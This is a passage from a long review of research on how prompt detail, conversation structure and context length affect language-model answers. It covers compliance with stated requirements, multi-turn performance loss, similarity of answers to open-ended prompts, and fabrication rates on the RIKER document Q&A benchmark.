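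Relying on a model's defaults is also risky because an update can change them after a developer has tested the prompt. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Meta's Llama 3 family. Across these updates, scores fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One GPT-4o update, from May to August 2024, made answers 48% less likely to be easy to skim when the prompt did not ask for this.

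Stating every requirement in the prompt also causes losses, because models meet a smaller share of them when the list is long. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one stated. With 19 stated, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%. If failures were independent, an answer would meet all 19 about 78% of the time at a rate of 98.7% each, but less than 5% of the time at 85.0%. A few of the requirements conflict with each other, but conflict doesn't explain all the losses. For example, GPT-4o's compliance with a request for analogies and examples fell by 81.3 percentage points.

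Shortening an overloaded prompt can improve it. Yang and colleagues started from prompts with 19 requirements and used a search procedure that tried different subsets and kept the one with the best results. The search dropped about half of the requirements, more often those that Llama 3.3 70B tended to meet anyway. This cut the length of the prompts by 41% to 45% and raised average compliance with the full list by 3.8%. In contrast, OpenAI's tool for improving prompts expanded those for the travel task from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200, and compliance stayed at about 80%.

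All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may handle longer lists. More fundamentally, the scores measure only compliance, so an answer that gives the wrong visa rule still meets the requirement to mention visas.

### Where extra detail stops helping

To find how much detail is enough, a study has to test several levels of detail on the same task, because comparing prompts with and without a requirement cannot show this. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) removed one to three sentences from stories, news reports and encyclopedia articles, and had 20 open models fill the 9,142 gaps under five sets of instructions. Automatic measures scored how closely the new text resembled the missing sentences, and GPT-4.1-mini rated its quality out of 5.

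| Instructions | Similarity to the original | Quality out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the text with its gap | 0.298 | 3.70 |
| One general instruction | 0.345 | 3.76 |
| A paragraph describing the sub-tasks | 0.348 | 3.80 |
| A bulleted list of the sub-tasks | 0.344 | 3.78 |
| The list plus worked examples | 0.295 | 3.64 |

Nearly all of the gain in similarity came from telling the models what the task was. The next two levels made little difference, and the last one erased the gain. The last level added worked examples as well as more detail, so the drop doesn't show that too much detail does harm. Hossain and colleagues suspect that the examples drew the models' attention away from the story. One small model, DeepSeek-Qwen-1.5B, accounts for more than a third of the fall in average quality, while Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Small produced their best output with the examples.

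The surrounding story stayed the same at every level. The longer instructions described the task more fully but contained no further clues about the missing events, so one would expect a plateau.

*DETAIL Matters* (Kim, 2025) found much steeper gains. GPT-4 wrote 30 reasoning tasks in detail and then made each one vaguer in two steps, which reduced the average prompt from 124 tokens to 57. GPT-4's accuracy was 60% on the vague versions, 70% on the intermediate ones and 83% on the detailed ones. For OpenAI's smaller o3-mini, the figures were 34%, 51% and 68%. The benefit depended heavily on the type of task. Accuracy rose from 45% to 92% on mathematical problems, but only from 71% to 79% on everyday common sense and from 52% to 54% on decision-making.

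Kim told GPT-4 to remove "guidance and constraints" to create the vague versions, which may have left some mathematical problems without a definite answer. Most of the tasks probably remained answerable, since GPT-4 reached 75% on the vague versions when it worked through each one five times and took a majority vote. The ordering of the tasks is plausible, but the exact gains deserve little weight because nobody checked the tasks by hand, each category had only six, and a language model graded the answers.

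Together, Kim's results and the story experiment fit the theoretical point that detail helps when it changes which answer is best. A number in a mathematical problem changes the best answer, but a longer description of how to fill a gap mostly does not.

### The same details, one message at a time

In a chat, people often add details only after they see the first answer. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested whether details help as much when they come late. They took 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including coding and arithmetic, and split each into pieces. In one problem, the user first asks how much profit a friend made on a house, and later mentions the purchase price, the repairs and the rise in value. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The team ran every conversation ten times with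 each of 15 models.

Splitting the instructions across several messages lowered performance by 39% on average. Rewording explains little of this drop, because the models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they received all the pieces in a single message. Performance fell even though the scoring favored the split conversations, where a model could attempt an answer after every message and got credit for its best one (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026, conference version).

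Most of the loss came from inconsistency between runs. A model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by about 16%, while the gap between its better and worse runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. Lowering the temperature to zero nearly removes this variation for single messages, but here it still left a gap of about 30 points.

Laban and colleagues trace the problem to early guesses. The models often proposed a complete solution before they had the details, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then built on that solution when the details arrived. An early wrong answer stays in the context and acts much like a distractor. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two messages were enough to produce the effect.

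An experiment with repetition supports this account. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% when the details arrived one by one and 65.3% when each new message repeated the earlier ones. It scored 76.6% when a final message restated everything, and 90.9% when a single message contained everything from the start. The final restatement held the same information as the single message, so the remaining 14-point gap probably comes from what was already in the conversation, including the model's own earlier attempts.

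Newer models still have the problem. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The drop depends on the task, and some of the models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on 750 questions that each require combining several facts and were split across messages. Scores fell by 17% when the models relied on what they had learned in training. With retrieval, scores fell by 11.7% if the search used all of the user's messages and by 16.3% if it used only the latest one.

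Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the diagnosis. They think a model that answers early is sensibly guessing what an average user wants, and the simulated user never objects when the guess is wrong. They argue that neither larger models nor better training alone can close the gap, because the conversation lacks the information needed to determine the user's intent.

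This is right about the first message, because no model can know details the user hasn't given, such as which bridge they have in mind. It does not explain failures after the last message, when the conversation contains every detail and the same details would have been enough in a single message. Training also seems to help more than Liu and colleagues allow. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training five models to hold off answering in the middle of a conversation and to match the answers they give when a single message contains every detail. It concludes that training can largely close the gap, although the test covers only about 100 instructions per task and the user never withdraws or changes a requirement.

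### Rewriting the prompt, or asking

Liu and colleagues propose a second model that rewrites the conversation as one complete instruction before the main model answers. The second model can gather details scattered across the conversation, but it has less information to use when the user asks a single question with no earlier conversation.

*No One Size Fits All* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of rewriting single questions, using GPT-4o both to rewrite and to answer. Average accuracy across 16 sets of questions was 68.1% without rewriting and 68.2% with either paraphrasing or simplifying. Resolving vague references lowered accuracy to 66.1%, defining terms to 65.8%, and expanding the question with more detail to 61.9%. The added detail came from what GPT-4o already knew or guessed, so the expanded questions were more specific but gave it no new information.

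The researchers' system, QueryBandits, chooses a rewrite for each question based on 17 features, such as whether the question requires specialist knowledge. It then uses a score for the resulting answer to adjust its later choices toward rewrites that have worked on similar questions. The best version reached 76.6%.

The features probably don't explain this gain, because a simpler learner that ignored them reached 75.6%. Yet choosing the best fixed option (including no rewriting) for each set of questions in hindsight would average only 69.0%, so the learning runs may have differed from the fixed ones in some other way. The system also needs reference answers to learn from, which a person with a genuine question doesn't have.

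In an image-generation experiment, people improved their prompts, but automatic rewriting hindered them. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture over at least ten attempts. They randomly assigned each person OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or the more capable DALL-E 3, without telling them which. Compared with people given DALL-E 2, those given DALL-E 3 came closer to the target and wrote prompts that were 24% longer.

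To divide the credit, the researchers later ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3. The better model accounted for 51% of the improvement and the better prompts for 48%. In the opposite test, the DALL-E 3 group's prompts brought no clear benefit when DALL-E 2 processed them, so the extra detail paid off only with a model that could use it. For a third group, GPT-4 secretly rewrote each prompt before it reached DALL-E 3. This erased 58% of the gain over DALL-E 2, often because GPT-4 had added irrelevant details or changed the meaning. (MIT Sloan's *Study*, a summary of the experiment for managers, misreports the 58% as a fall in performance itself.)

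The total improvement was modest, at 0.19 standard deviations. The task also suited trial and error unusually well, because participants could see the target and compare each attempt with it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a fact they don't know has nothing to compare the answer with.

A clarifying question avoids the rewriter's problem, because the user usually has the missing detail. The benefit can be roughly estimated from Sadi and colleagues' counts. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about 229 of the shortened questions, and they had answered about 54% of the full versions of those questions correctly. If a user's reply works as well as a full question, the models should reach that same success rate after one more message. If they always asked, their accuracy across all the questions could rise from 31.8% to about 60%, their score on the full versions.

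Asking also takes the user's time, and Liu and colleagues point out that people typically expect a provisional answer right away. A model could instead answer immediately and include its assumption about the subject, so that the user could correct a wrong assumption in the next message. The multi-turn experiments suggest the correction would not always take full effect.

### Facts that a clearer question cannot supply

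The ceiling of about 60% reflects errors that no clarification would prevent. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, models given full questions were wrong 18.4% of the time on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia, and 45.3% of the time on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Most of these questions already named their subject and had a definite answer, so better wording could do little to correct errors that arose because the models lacked the fact or had learned a false one.

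Detail in a question rules out some answers. Geronimo's name rules out the tribes of other chiefs, and a request to cover visas rules out an itinerary that ignores them, but neither contains the fact the user wants. The freezer owner's detailed question didn't contain the length of the warranty either, so if the model never learned it, it has to come from a document. An instruction not to make anything up also adds no facts, though it may change how often a model answers.

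## Experiments that measure how alike answers to short open-ended prompts are

To measure how generic answers are, researchers send the same short prompt to one model many times, or to many models, and compare the answers with each other. The experiments that removed or added detail scored each answer on its own.

### What a similarity score measures

Nobody can compare thousands of answers by hand, so most teams use an embedding model. This is a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

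$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A score of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. Fifty answers to a prompt make 1,225 pairs, and averaging the pairs' scores gives one number for the prompt.

That similarity score means little without a baseline. If 50 people each write a metaphor about time and no two have the same idea, an embedding model will still rate their answers as fairly similar, because they are all short English sentences about time. A score of 0.8 is evidence of sameness only if a varied set of answers to the same prompt would score lower.

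Very different sets of answers can also have the same average similarity. Suppose two answers with the same idea score 0.85 and two with different ideas score 0.70. If 80% of the answers share one idea and the rest each have a different idea, about 64% of the pairs match and the average is 0.80. A set in which every answer expresses the same idea, but with slightly more varied wording, could have the same average.

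### A river, a weaver and a missing baseline

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests of 15 to 200 characters that people had sent to GPT-4. They then gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. Each model answered each prompt 50 times at a temperature of 1.0, so those 25 models produced 125,000 answers.

The answers were very similar by this measure. For 79% of the combinations of model and prompt, the average similarity of the 50 answers was above 0.8, while answers to different prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82 for pairs of models. Some shared wording. When asked to describe a line of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's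 Qwen models gave exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

The study's main example is the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". Jiang and colleagues plotted the 1,250 answers from the 25 models in two dimensions and saw two groups, a large one that compares time to a river and a smaller one that compares it to a weaver.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reject this description. They repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and twelve topics, and found that a two-dimensional plot captures only 25% to 41% of the variation among the answers. They also had Claude Fable 5 label what each of the 750 answers about time compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. A weaver appeared in 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket, and there were dozens of rarer comparisons. The shares add up to more than 100% because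 some answers contained several metaphors. The pattern was similar in 2,150 answers that Jiang's team shared from 43 of its own models, where a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

This corrects the description, but the answers still look much alike. Much of the tail comes from 132 answers that gave several metaphors, and most of those answers came from five of the 15 models. Of the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river. Schaeffer and colleagues also calculate an "effective number" of metaphors, which would be 3 if three metaphors were equally common. It is 6.2 for all the answers and only 1.9 for those with one metaphor. They do not dispute this concentration, but they point out that time is an unusually favorable example of it, since each model's answers varied less on this topic than on any of the other eleven.

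Their criticism of the baseline, which is the similarity between answers to different prompts, matters more. Such answers share no topic, vocabulary or format, so almost any sensible writer's answers to a single prompt would be more alike. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They identified these pairs in two ways, with labels from a language model and with clusters of vectors.

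| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (clusters) | 0.72 | 32% |

A pair of answers can therefore pass the 0.8 threshold without sharing an idea. Jiang and colleagues report that 61.2% of same-prompt pairs passed it even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than the original baseline suggested.

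The size of the excess is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues describe the 61.2% as a share of pairs, but their charts appear to show the share of prompts whose *average* similarity falls in each range. The stricter baseline may be too high because it consists entirely of answers by language models. If the models share a writing style, that style may raise the similarity of answers with different ideas.

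A third measurement in *Artificial Hivemind* counts how many models wrote the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 for each prompt. The average was about eight. It would be one if every model had its own distinct style, and about 22 if the models were interchangeable. The measurement has no baseline for varied writers, so nobody knows what the average would be for 25 of them.

Neither team has a set of human answers to the same prompts. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so human writers might favor that comparison too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but dropped it because they suspected AI had written most of the submissions.

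Jiang and colleagues do not seem to have replied separately, but the current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the passages its critics quote. A caption that described "two primary clusters" now refers to "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection". The paper also now states that the comparison with different prompts is not a matched baseline. It used to conclude that the remedy had to come from training, but now presents training as one part of a broader solution.

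The two teams agree on the basic measurement. Schaeffer and colleagues tested a group of models that included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805 across all twelve topics. Newer models had not lowered the score, however it is interpreted.

### How varied people are

Two other studies do include human answers. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models. One test is to list unusual uses for everyday objects such as a fork or a book, and another is to list ten words that are as unrelated as possible. Because the answers are short lists, shared habits of phrasing affect the similarity scores less than they would in stories or essays.

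The models did as well as people or better on individual creativity, but their answers resembled each other much more than people's answers did. This held when the comparison used only one model from each developer. Telling the models to be more creative narrowed the gap slightly. Because some participants might have secretly used AI, Wenger and Kenett also used data that other researchers had collected in person before AI tools were common. The models tested are now old, with GPT-4o among the newest.

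Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on two tasks that teachers give them. The models wrote mathematics problems, for comparison with 1,477 problems from a published curriculum, and comments on student essays, for comparison with 3,021 comments by 61 experienced teachers. The models' texts were 51% more similar to one another than the human texts were when measured with embeddings, and 78% more similar when measured by shared sequences of words.

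The human and model texts also differed in what they asked students to do. About 49% of the human problems asked for a computation, compared with 81% of the models'. Direct corrections, such as replacing a misspelled word, made up 25% of the teachers' comments and 56% of the models'. The models mostly wrote more of the kinds of problems and comments that were already most common among people, and rarely asked a student to find the flaw in someone's reasoning or to connect two ideas.

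The comparison is fairer for the essays than for the mathematics. The curriculum's authors presumably wrote their problems as a set and avoided repetition, and the researchers removed any duplicates, whereas each model wrote one problem at a time from the same summary of a unit. This probably explains part of the larger gap in mathematics, where the models' embedding similarity was 41% to 112% above the human level, compared with 27% to 50% for essay comments. The essay gap grew to between 48% and 59% when the team masked quotations and suggested wording, so details of each essay accounted for more of the variety in the models' comments than in the teachers' comments.

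These results also complicate the claim about thin prompts, because the prompts were not especially thin. For the essay task, the models received the assignment and the student's whole essay. That was enough for them to comment specifically on the essay, but they still made only a few types of comment.

### Asking for something original

The simplest way to get less typical answers is to ask the model for them. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor prompt, including one that asked for an original metaphor without clichés and one that told the model it was a poet known for startling images. All five spread the answers' vectors out more. The poet prompt led to a 66% increase, within models, in a measure of how many independent directions the answers vary in.

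It is less clear that the range of ideas widened. Among answers whose idea the labeling model could identify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. But the share of answers whose idea it could not identify about doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The team did not assess the quality of the new metaphors.

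In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of the prompt, the model and chance. They gave 12 models ten prompts asking for uses of a plastic bottle and ran each combination 100 times, for 12,000 responses. An automatic system scored the ideas for originality from 1 to 5.

| Source of variation in originality | Share |
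|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% |
| Choice of prompt | 36.4% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12.1% |
| Repeated runs of the same prompt on the same model | 10.6% |

The prompt therefore mattered almost as much as the model, but these shares depend on which prompts the researchers chose. Three prompts raised originality: one assigned the model a highly creative persona, one suggested fields to draw on, such as art and survival, and one warned against generic ideas. Adding an example, adding an instruction to think step by step, and paraphrasing, reordering or misspelling the basic prompt did not help significantly. If all ten prompts had been minor variations like these, the prompt's share would have been close to zero.

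When Haase and colleagues added an instruction not to use titles or colons, the share of unique ideas fell by 5.9 percentage points. Models that normally introduce an idea with a title and a colon used the same plain phrasings instead, and some common ideas, such as building a miniature greenhouse, appeared more than 100 times in identical words.

These results concern a single object, and originality doesn't quite measure how much answers differ from each other, since a hundred people could receive the same unusual idea. The successful prompts told the model what kind of answer to give but contained almost no information about the user's situation. The experiment did not test what happens when a person adds their budget, location and purpose to a prompt.

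### Adding unrelated words and facts

Even meaningless extra text can make answers more varied. Agrawal and Goyal (2026), in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, gave four models 100 prompts such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors", repeating each prompt 100 times. Google's small Gemma 3 4B model gave only 18 different names across the 100 lists for a typical prompt. Starting the prompt with a random word raised this to 35. The effect was much smaller for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the number rose from 16 to 18.

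Strings of random letters worked as well as real words for Gemma, so the gain did not come from relevant information. However, the published figures for strings and words are identical to two decimal places, which may be a copying error. A plausible explanation for the gain is that any change in the opening text slightly shifts the probabilities of the next tokens, so the model picks different names over 100 runs with 100 different openings.

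Only one of these experiments varied how relevant the added text was. In *How Context Injection Shapes Creativity in LLM-Generated Alternative Uses*, Wong, Goes and colleagues asked four open models for 20 unusual uses of each of six household objects. In four of the conditions, each request came with a different snippet of up to about 50 words. The snippets covered the object, a related thing, an unrelated thing or a random dictionary entry. The table shows sample answers for a fork, with each condition's average novelty across all six objects.

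| Added snippet | Sample use for a fork | Novelty out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Loosening soil in a small potted plant | 69.0 |
| The history of forks | Carving meat, as early two-tined forks did | 80.8 |
| Pitchforks (related) | An improvised weapon for self-defense | 81.6 |
| Friesian horses (unrelated) | Teasing tangles out of a Friesian's leg hair | 81.1 |
| The virginal, an early keyboard instrument (random) | Plucking the strings of a virginal | 85.4 |

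Every kind of snippet raised the novelty scores. Facts about the object produced the most useful answers, with an average value score of 82.3 compared with 71.9 for the bare prompt. Only unrelated snippets significantly increased the number of categories the answers covered, from 9.4 to 12.4. On one measure of shared wording, answers with object facts overlapped more than answers to the bare prompt.

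The condition in which prompts included facts about the object is the most relevant to the claim about prompts with little information, and it offers limited support. Judges rated the answers as more useful when the prompt included these facts, but the answers were not clearly more varied.

Even the gains are hard to interpret. The same four models wrote the answers and judged them, with no human raters. Carving meat is also not a new use for a fork. Each of the 20 requests included a different snippet and an instruction to use it, so some variety was built in. The sample answers suggest that models often just joined the object to whatever the snippet mentioned. The bare prompt had no such instruction, so Wong and colleagues added the snippets and the instruction at the same time.

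### When the barest prompt is the most varied

A study of formatting seems at first to contradict the idea that prompts with little information lead to similar answers. Chat software normally wraps each prompt in a template, with markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five small open models the same instructions with and without the template. Answers were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons across nine tasks. When Llama 3 8B continued short stories, for example, the average distance between its answers (one minus the cosine similarity) was 0.38 without the template and 0.19 with it.

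Even plain labels for the two speakers reduced variety. In another test, Yun and colleagues requested a random news item 1,024 times. The prompt alone produced headlines about sports, health and politics, among other subjects, while the prompt with the template produced mostly science headlines.

However, the template adds formatting and no information about the task, so the result doesn't show that context makes answers more generic. The likely cause is training. Models learn to be helpful assistants from examples that use the template, so its markers may trigger habits learned there, possibly including the preference for typical answers. A model without its template may also stray from the task, which would count as variety. Yun and colleagues show that a prompt's length is a poor guide to how generic the answers will be, because a few markers can have a large effect. Chat app users generally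 cannot remove these markers.

### Image loops that forget the prompt

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to LLaVA, a model that describes images. The generator drew a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described the picture, and the generator drew a new one from that description, without the original prompt. The researchers ran 700 loops for 100 rounds each, at seven temperature settings.

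The loops received no new input after the first prompt, and all of them ended in one of 12 stock scenes, such as stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors. One prompt described a prime minister studying strategy documents while trying to win support for a fragile peace deal. By round 34 the picture showed a classical library, and by round 100 it showed a luxurious sitting room with red sofas.

Milton reports in *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* that the loops also converged with longer, more elaborate starting prompts and with other pairs of models. In runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures sometimes switched suddenly from one stock scene to another.

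Each description loses some details, and the system fills the gaps in the next picture with whatever is common in its training data. After enough rounds, only the common material remains. This fits the idea that models fall back on typical content where information is missing. But few people would set up such a loop of image systems, and a chatbot answers a single prompt from the original words. Elgammal (2026), in *'Visual elevator music'*, notes that people also lose details when they caption pictures. He nevertheless concludes that cultural stagnation is "already happening", which is far more than these loops can establish. Repeating the experiment with people would show how much of the drift is specific to machines.

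### The experiment that is missing

Experiments show that answers to short open-ended prompts are often alike, and that asking for originality or adding unrelated text can change them. These experiments do not directly show that the answers are alike because the prompts contain too little information. Few studies vary the amount of relevant context while keeping the task fixed, so that explanation is partly an inference from theory and from experiments on unstated requirements.

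Testing whether detail makes answers less generic requires comparing answers to different people who supply different information. Adding detail to one prompt and measuring similarity again would not settle the question, because detail can make repeated answers more alike. If someone asks for a metaphor that compares time to a glacier, all 50 answers will be about glaciers and their similarity will probably rise. Yet each answer is less generic than "time is a river", because few other people will get a metaphor about a glacier.

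A direct test could use the iPhone cases. Researchers could recruit 100 sellers with different products and have a model write a description for each, first from the bare request, then with three facts about the product, and then with ten. They would mask names, prices and materials, as Tan and colleagues masked quotations, because any added fact would otherwise make the texts look different. They would also have human copywriters write descriptions from the same facts for comparison. If the masked descriptions became less alike as facts were added, and approached the human level, too little context would be a cause of generic answers. If they stayed alike, the cause would more likely be how developers train the models.

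When commenting on essays, the models had all the relevant text and still relied on fewer types of comment than teachers did. But no condition gave the models less context, so their comments might have been even more alike without the essays.

Methods that raise similarity-based scores may also leave the underlying habits in place. Tan's team used verbalized sampling, asking models for 20 answers at once, each with an estimated probability. On the mathematics task, this lowered the similarity of Gemini 3.5 Flash's problems from 0.54 to 0.34, about the human level of 0.35. Yet when the team used prompts of this kind across all the models, 64% of the problems still called for a computation, compared with 49% of those written by humans. Much of the new variety came from different numbers and wording.

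### Generic answers and false ones

Similarity scores cannot distinguish true answers from false ones because they only compare answers with each other. Generic answers are often true, and models can give varied false answers, as when three models each invented a different meaning for the abbreviation PGGB.

Whether variety is good depends on the task. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) describes it as a virtue in creative work and an error in factual answers, and some requests involve both. Someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain should get the same facts about drug interactions every time, but may benefit from seeing a wide range of treatments.

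In the experiment with random words, half of Agrawal and Goyal's prompts asked for items ranked in some way. On these prompts, the random words raised Gemma's typical number of different answers from 22 to 32. That could be an improvement for "Name 10 influential hip-hop producers", but "Name 10 largest African countries by area" has only one correct set of ten. Any other country is an error, which the study's measure counts as greater diversity.

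## Counts of fabricated answers as documents get longer

Measuring a fabrication rate requires questions that the documents don't answer. These are hard to write for real documents, because someone has to read everything to be sure that an answer is missing, and the model may still know the answer from training. RIKER, a test by JV Roig of Kamiwaza AI, avoids both problems by making up the facts first and generating the documents from them (Roig, 2025, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*).

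### How RIKER works

1. A program fills a database with made-up people, companies, rents and dates. It draws names from shared lists, so the same sales agent can appear in a lease, a field report and a staff evaluation.
2. Templates turn the database into documents of these three kinds, with varying tone, section order and optional clauses. No language model takes part.
3. The program generates questions and looks up the answers in the database. Some concern one document, such as the monthly rent in a lease. Others require combining many, such as counting a landlord's leases.
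4. It adds questions that have no answer. Some ask about a person or company whose name comes from an unused part of the lists, so the name is plausible but appears in no document. Others ask about a missing detail, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause.
5. The model receives the whole collection with one question at a time, and a script checks its reply against the database. For the questions without an answer, only "unknown", "N/A" or an equivalent is correct.

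Roig's fabrication rate is the error rate on the questions from step 4. If a tenant does not exist, any specific rent the model gives must be wrong. The model may still have copied the figure from the prompt, for example from a tenant with a similar name. RIKER counts this as fabrication, although it resembles the freezer owner's "five years", which came from an outdated warranty. Longer prompts also contain more text to copy from. In the first study, the shortest collection contained 10 leases and the longest 60.

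### Thirty-five models at three lengths

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, ran the test on 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download. All 35 received a document collection of about 32,000 tokens, 26 also received one of 128,000, and 11 received one of 200,000. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperatures, and the whole study used 172 billion tokens. The table gives each selected model's lowest fabrication rate across the four temperatures.

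| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55% | 7.22% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.84% | 22.08% | 33.15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98% | 32.15% | not tested |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.44% | 52.22% | 52.09% |

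Most models fabricated more as the documents got longer. From 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the fabrication rate rose for 19 of the 26 models and fell for seven, and the median change was an increase of about 4 percentage points. All 11 models that ran at 200,000 tokens had a higher rate there than at 32,000, with a median increase of about 10 points.

The choice of model mattered far more than this. At 32,000 tokens, fabrication rates ranged from 1.19% for GLM 4.5 to 78.27% for one of IBM's small Granite models, with a median of about 25%.

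### How much of the rise is real

Roig's headline result is that none of the models tested at 200,000 tokens kept its fabrication rate below 10%. Four of the five models that were below 10% at 128,000 tokens were not tested at the longer length, because Roig excluded models that did not natively support it. The fifth, Qwen3 Next, reached 10.25%. The published percentages all fit a set of 233 unanswerable questions that each model received eight times. That would mean Qwen3 Next fabricated 191 of its 1,864 replies, and five fewer would have put it under 10%.

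The same reasoning applies to the best model, GLM 4.5, whose fabrication rate nearly tripled between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Its percentages are consistent with 12 fabrications in 1,008 replies at 32,000 tokens and 46 in 1,440 at 128,000. A model often gives the same reply when a question is repeated, so the 12 fabrications could come from as few as two questions and the 46 from as few as six.

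The first RIKER study shows how misleading a small set of questions can be. In that study, Qwen3 Next fabricated answers to 40.9% of the unanswerable questions at 32,000 tokens, but only 9.6% at 128,000 and 15.2% at 200,000, as if longer documents had helped. The shortest collection had only about 11 such questions, so a single question that the model always got wrong added nine points to its rate. Roig then retested ten models on four sets of 150 unanswerable questions, and Qwen3 Next's rate was 19.9%. (The paper's text describes the retest as using 128,000 tokens and its table as using 32,000. The token totals fit 32,000.)

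A small sample therefore explains about half of the 40.9%, but that still leaves a gap between 19.9% and the 7.04% in the 2026 study. DeepSeek V3.1's rate also fell, from 17.3% in the retest to 6.35%, while Qwen3 235B's rose from 15.5% to 19.84%. Picking each model's best temperature probably explains little of these changes. The studies used different questions, and the software that runs the models may also matter. At 32,000 tokens, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated 6.35% of the time on one group of servers and 14.38% on another. Roig suspects that different software versions caused the difference.

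These differences between studies are larger than the typical rise between lengths. Each length also had its own documents and questions, so slightly harder questions at 128,000 tokens could have raised most models' rates. The general rise is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

Llama 3.1 8B's fabrication rate fell by about 8 points between the two shorter lengths in the 2026 study but rose from 62.5% to 71.3% in the first study. Its overall accuracy in the 2026 study also fell, from 54% to 44%, so there is little reason to think that the longer documents helped it.

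The evidence for GLM 4.6's collapse at 200,000 tokens is much stronger. Both studies found it, with rates of 78.6% and 69.53%, and only its successor, GLM 4.7, showed a comparable jump on the same questions. However, both studies come from Roig, who notes that nobody has confirmed the results with a different test. Signal65 collaborated with Kamiwaza on *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER* (2026) and also provided servers for both of Roig's studies.

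### Long, or nearly full?

The 11 models have context windows of different sizes, so comparing them at 200,000 tokens can test the claim that fabrication rises near the limit of the window. According to their developers, GLM 4.6 and GLM 4.7 accept about 200,000 tokens, so the longest prompts roughly filled their windows. The Qwen3 models accept about 262,000, Llama 4 Maverick one million and Llama 4 Scout ten million.

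Between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, the fabrication rate rose by 56 percentage points for GLM 4.6 and 36 for GLM 4.7. For the other nine models, the change ranged from a 4-point fall to an 11-point rise. All 11 models were tested at roughly the same length, so length alone cannot explain this gap, but how close each model was to its context limit could.

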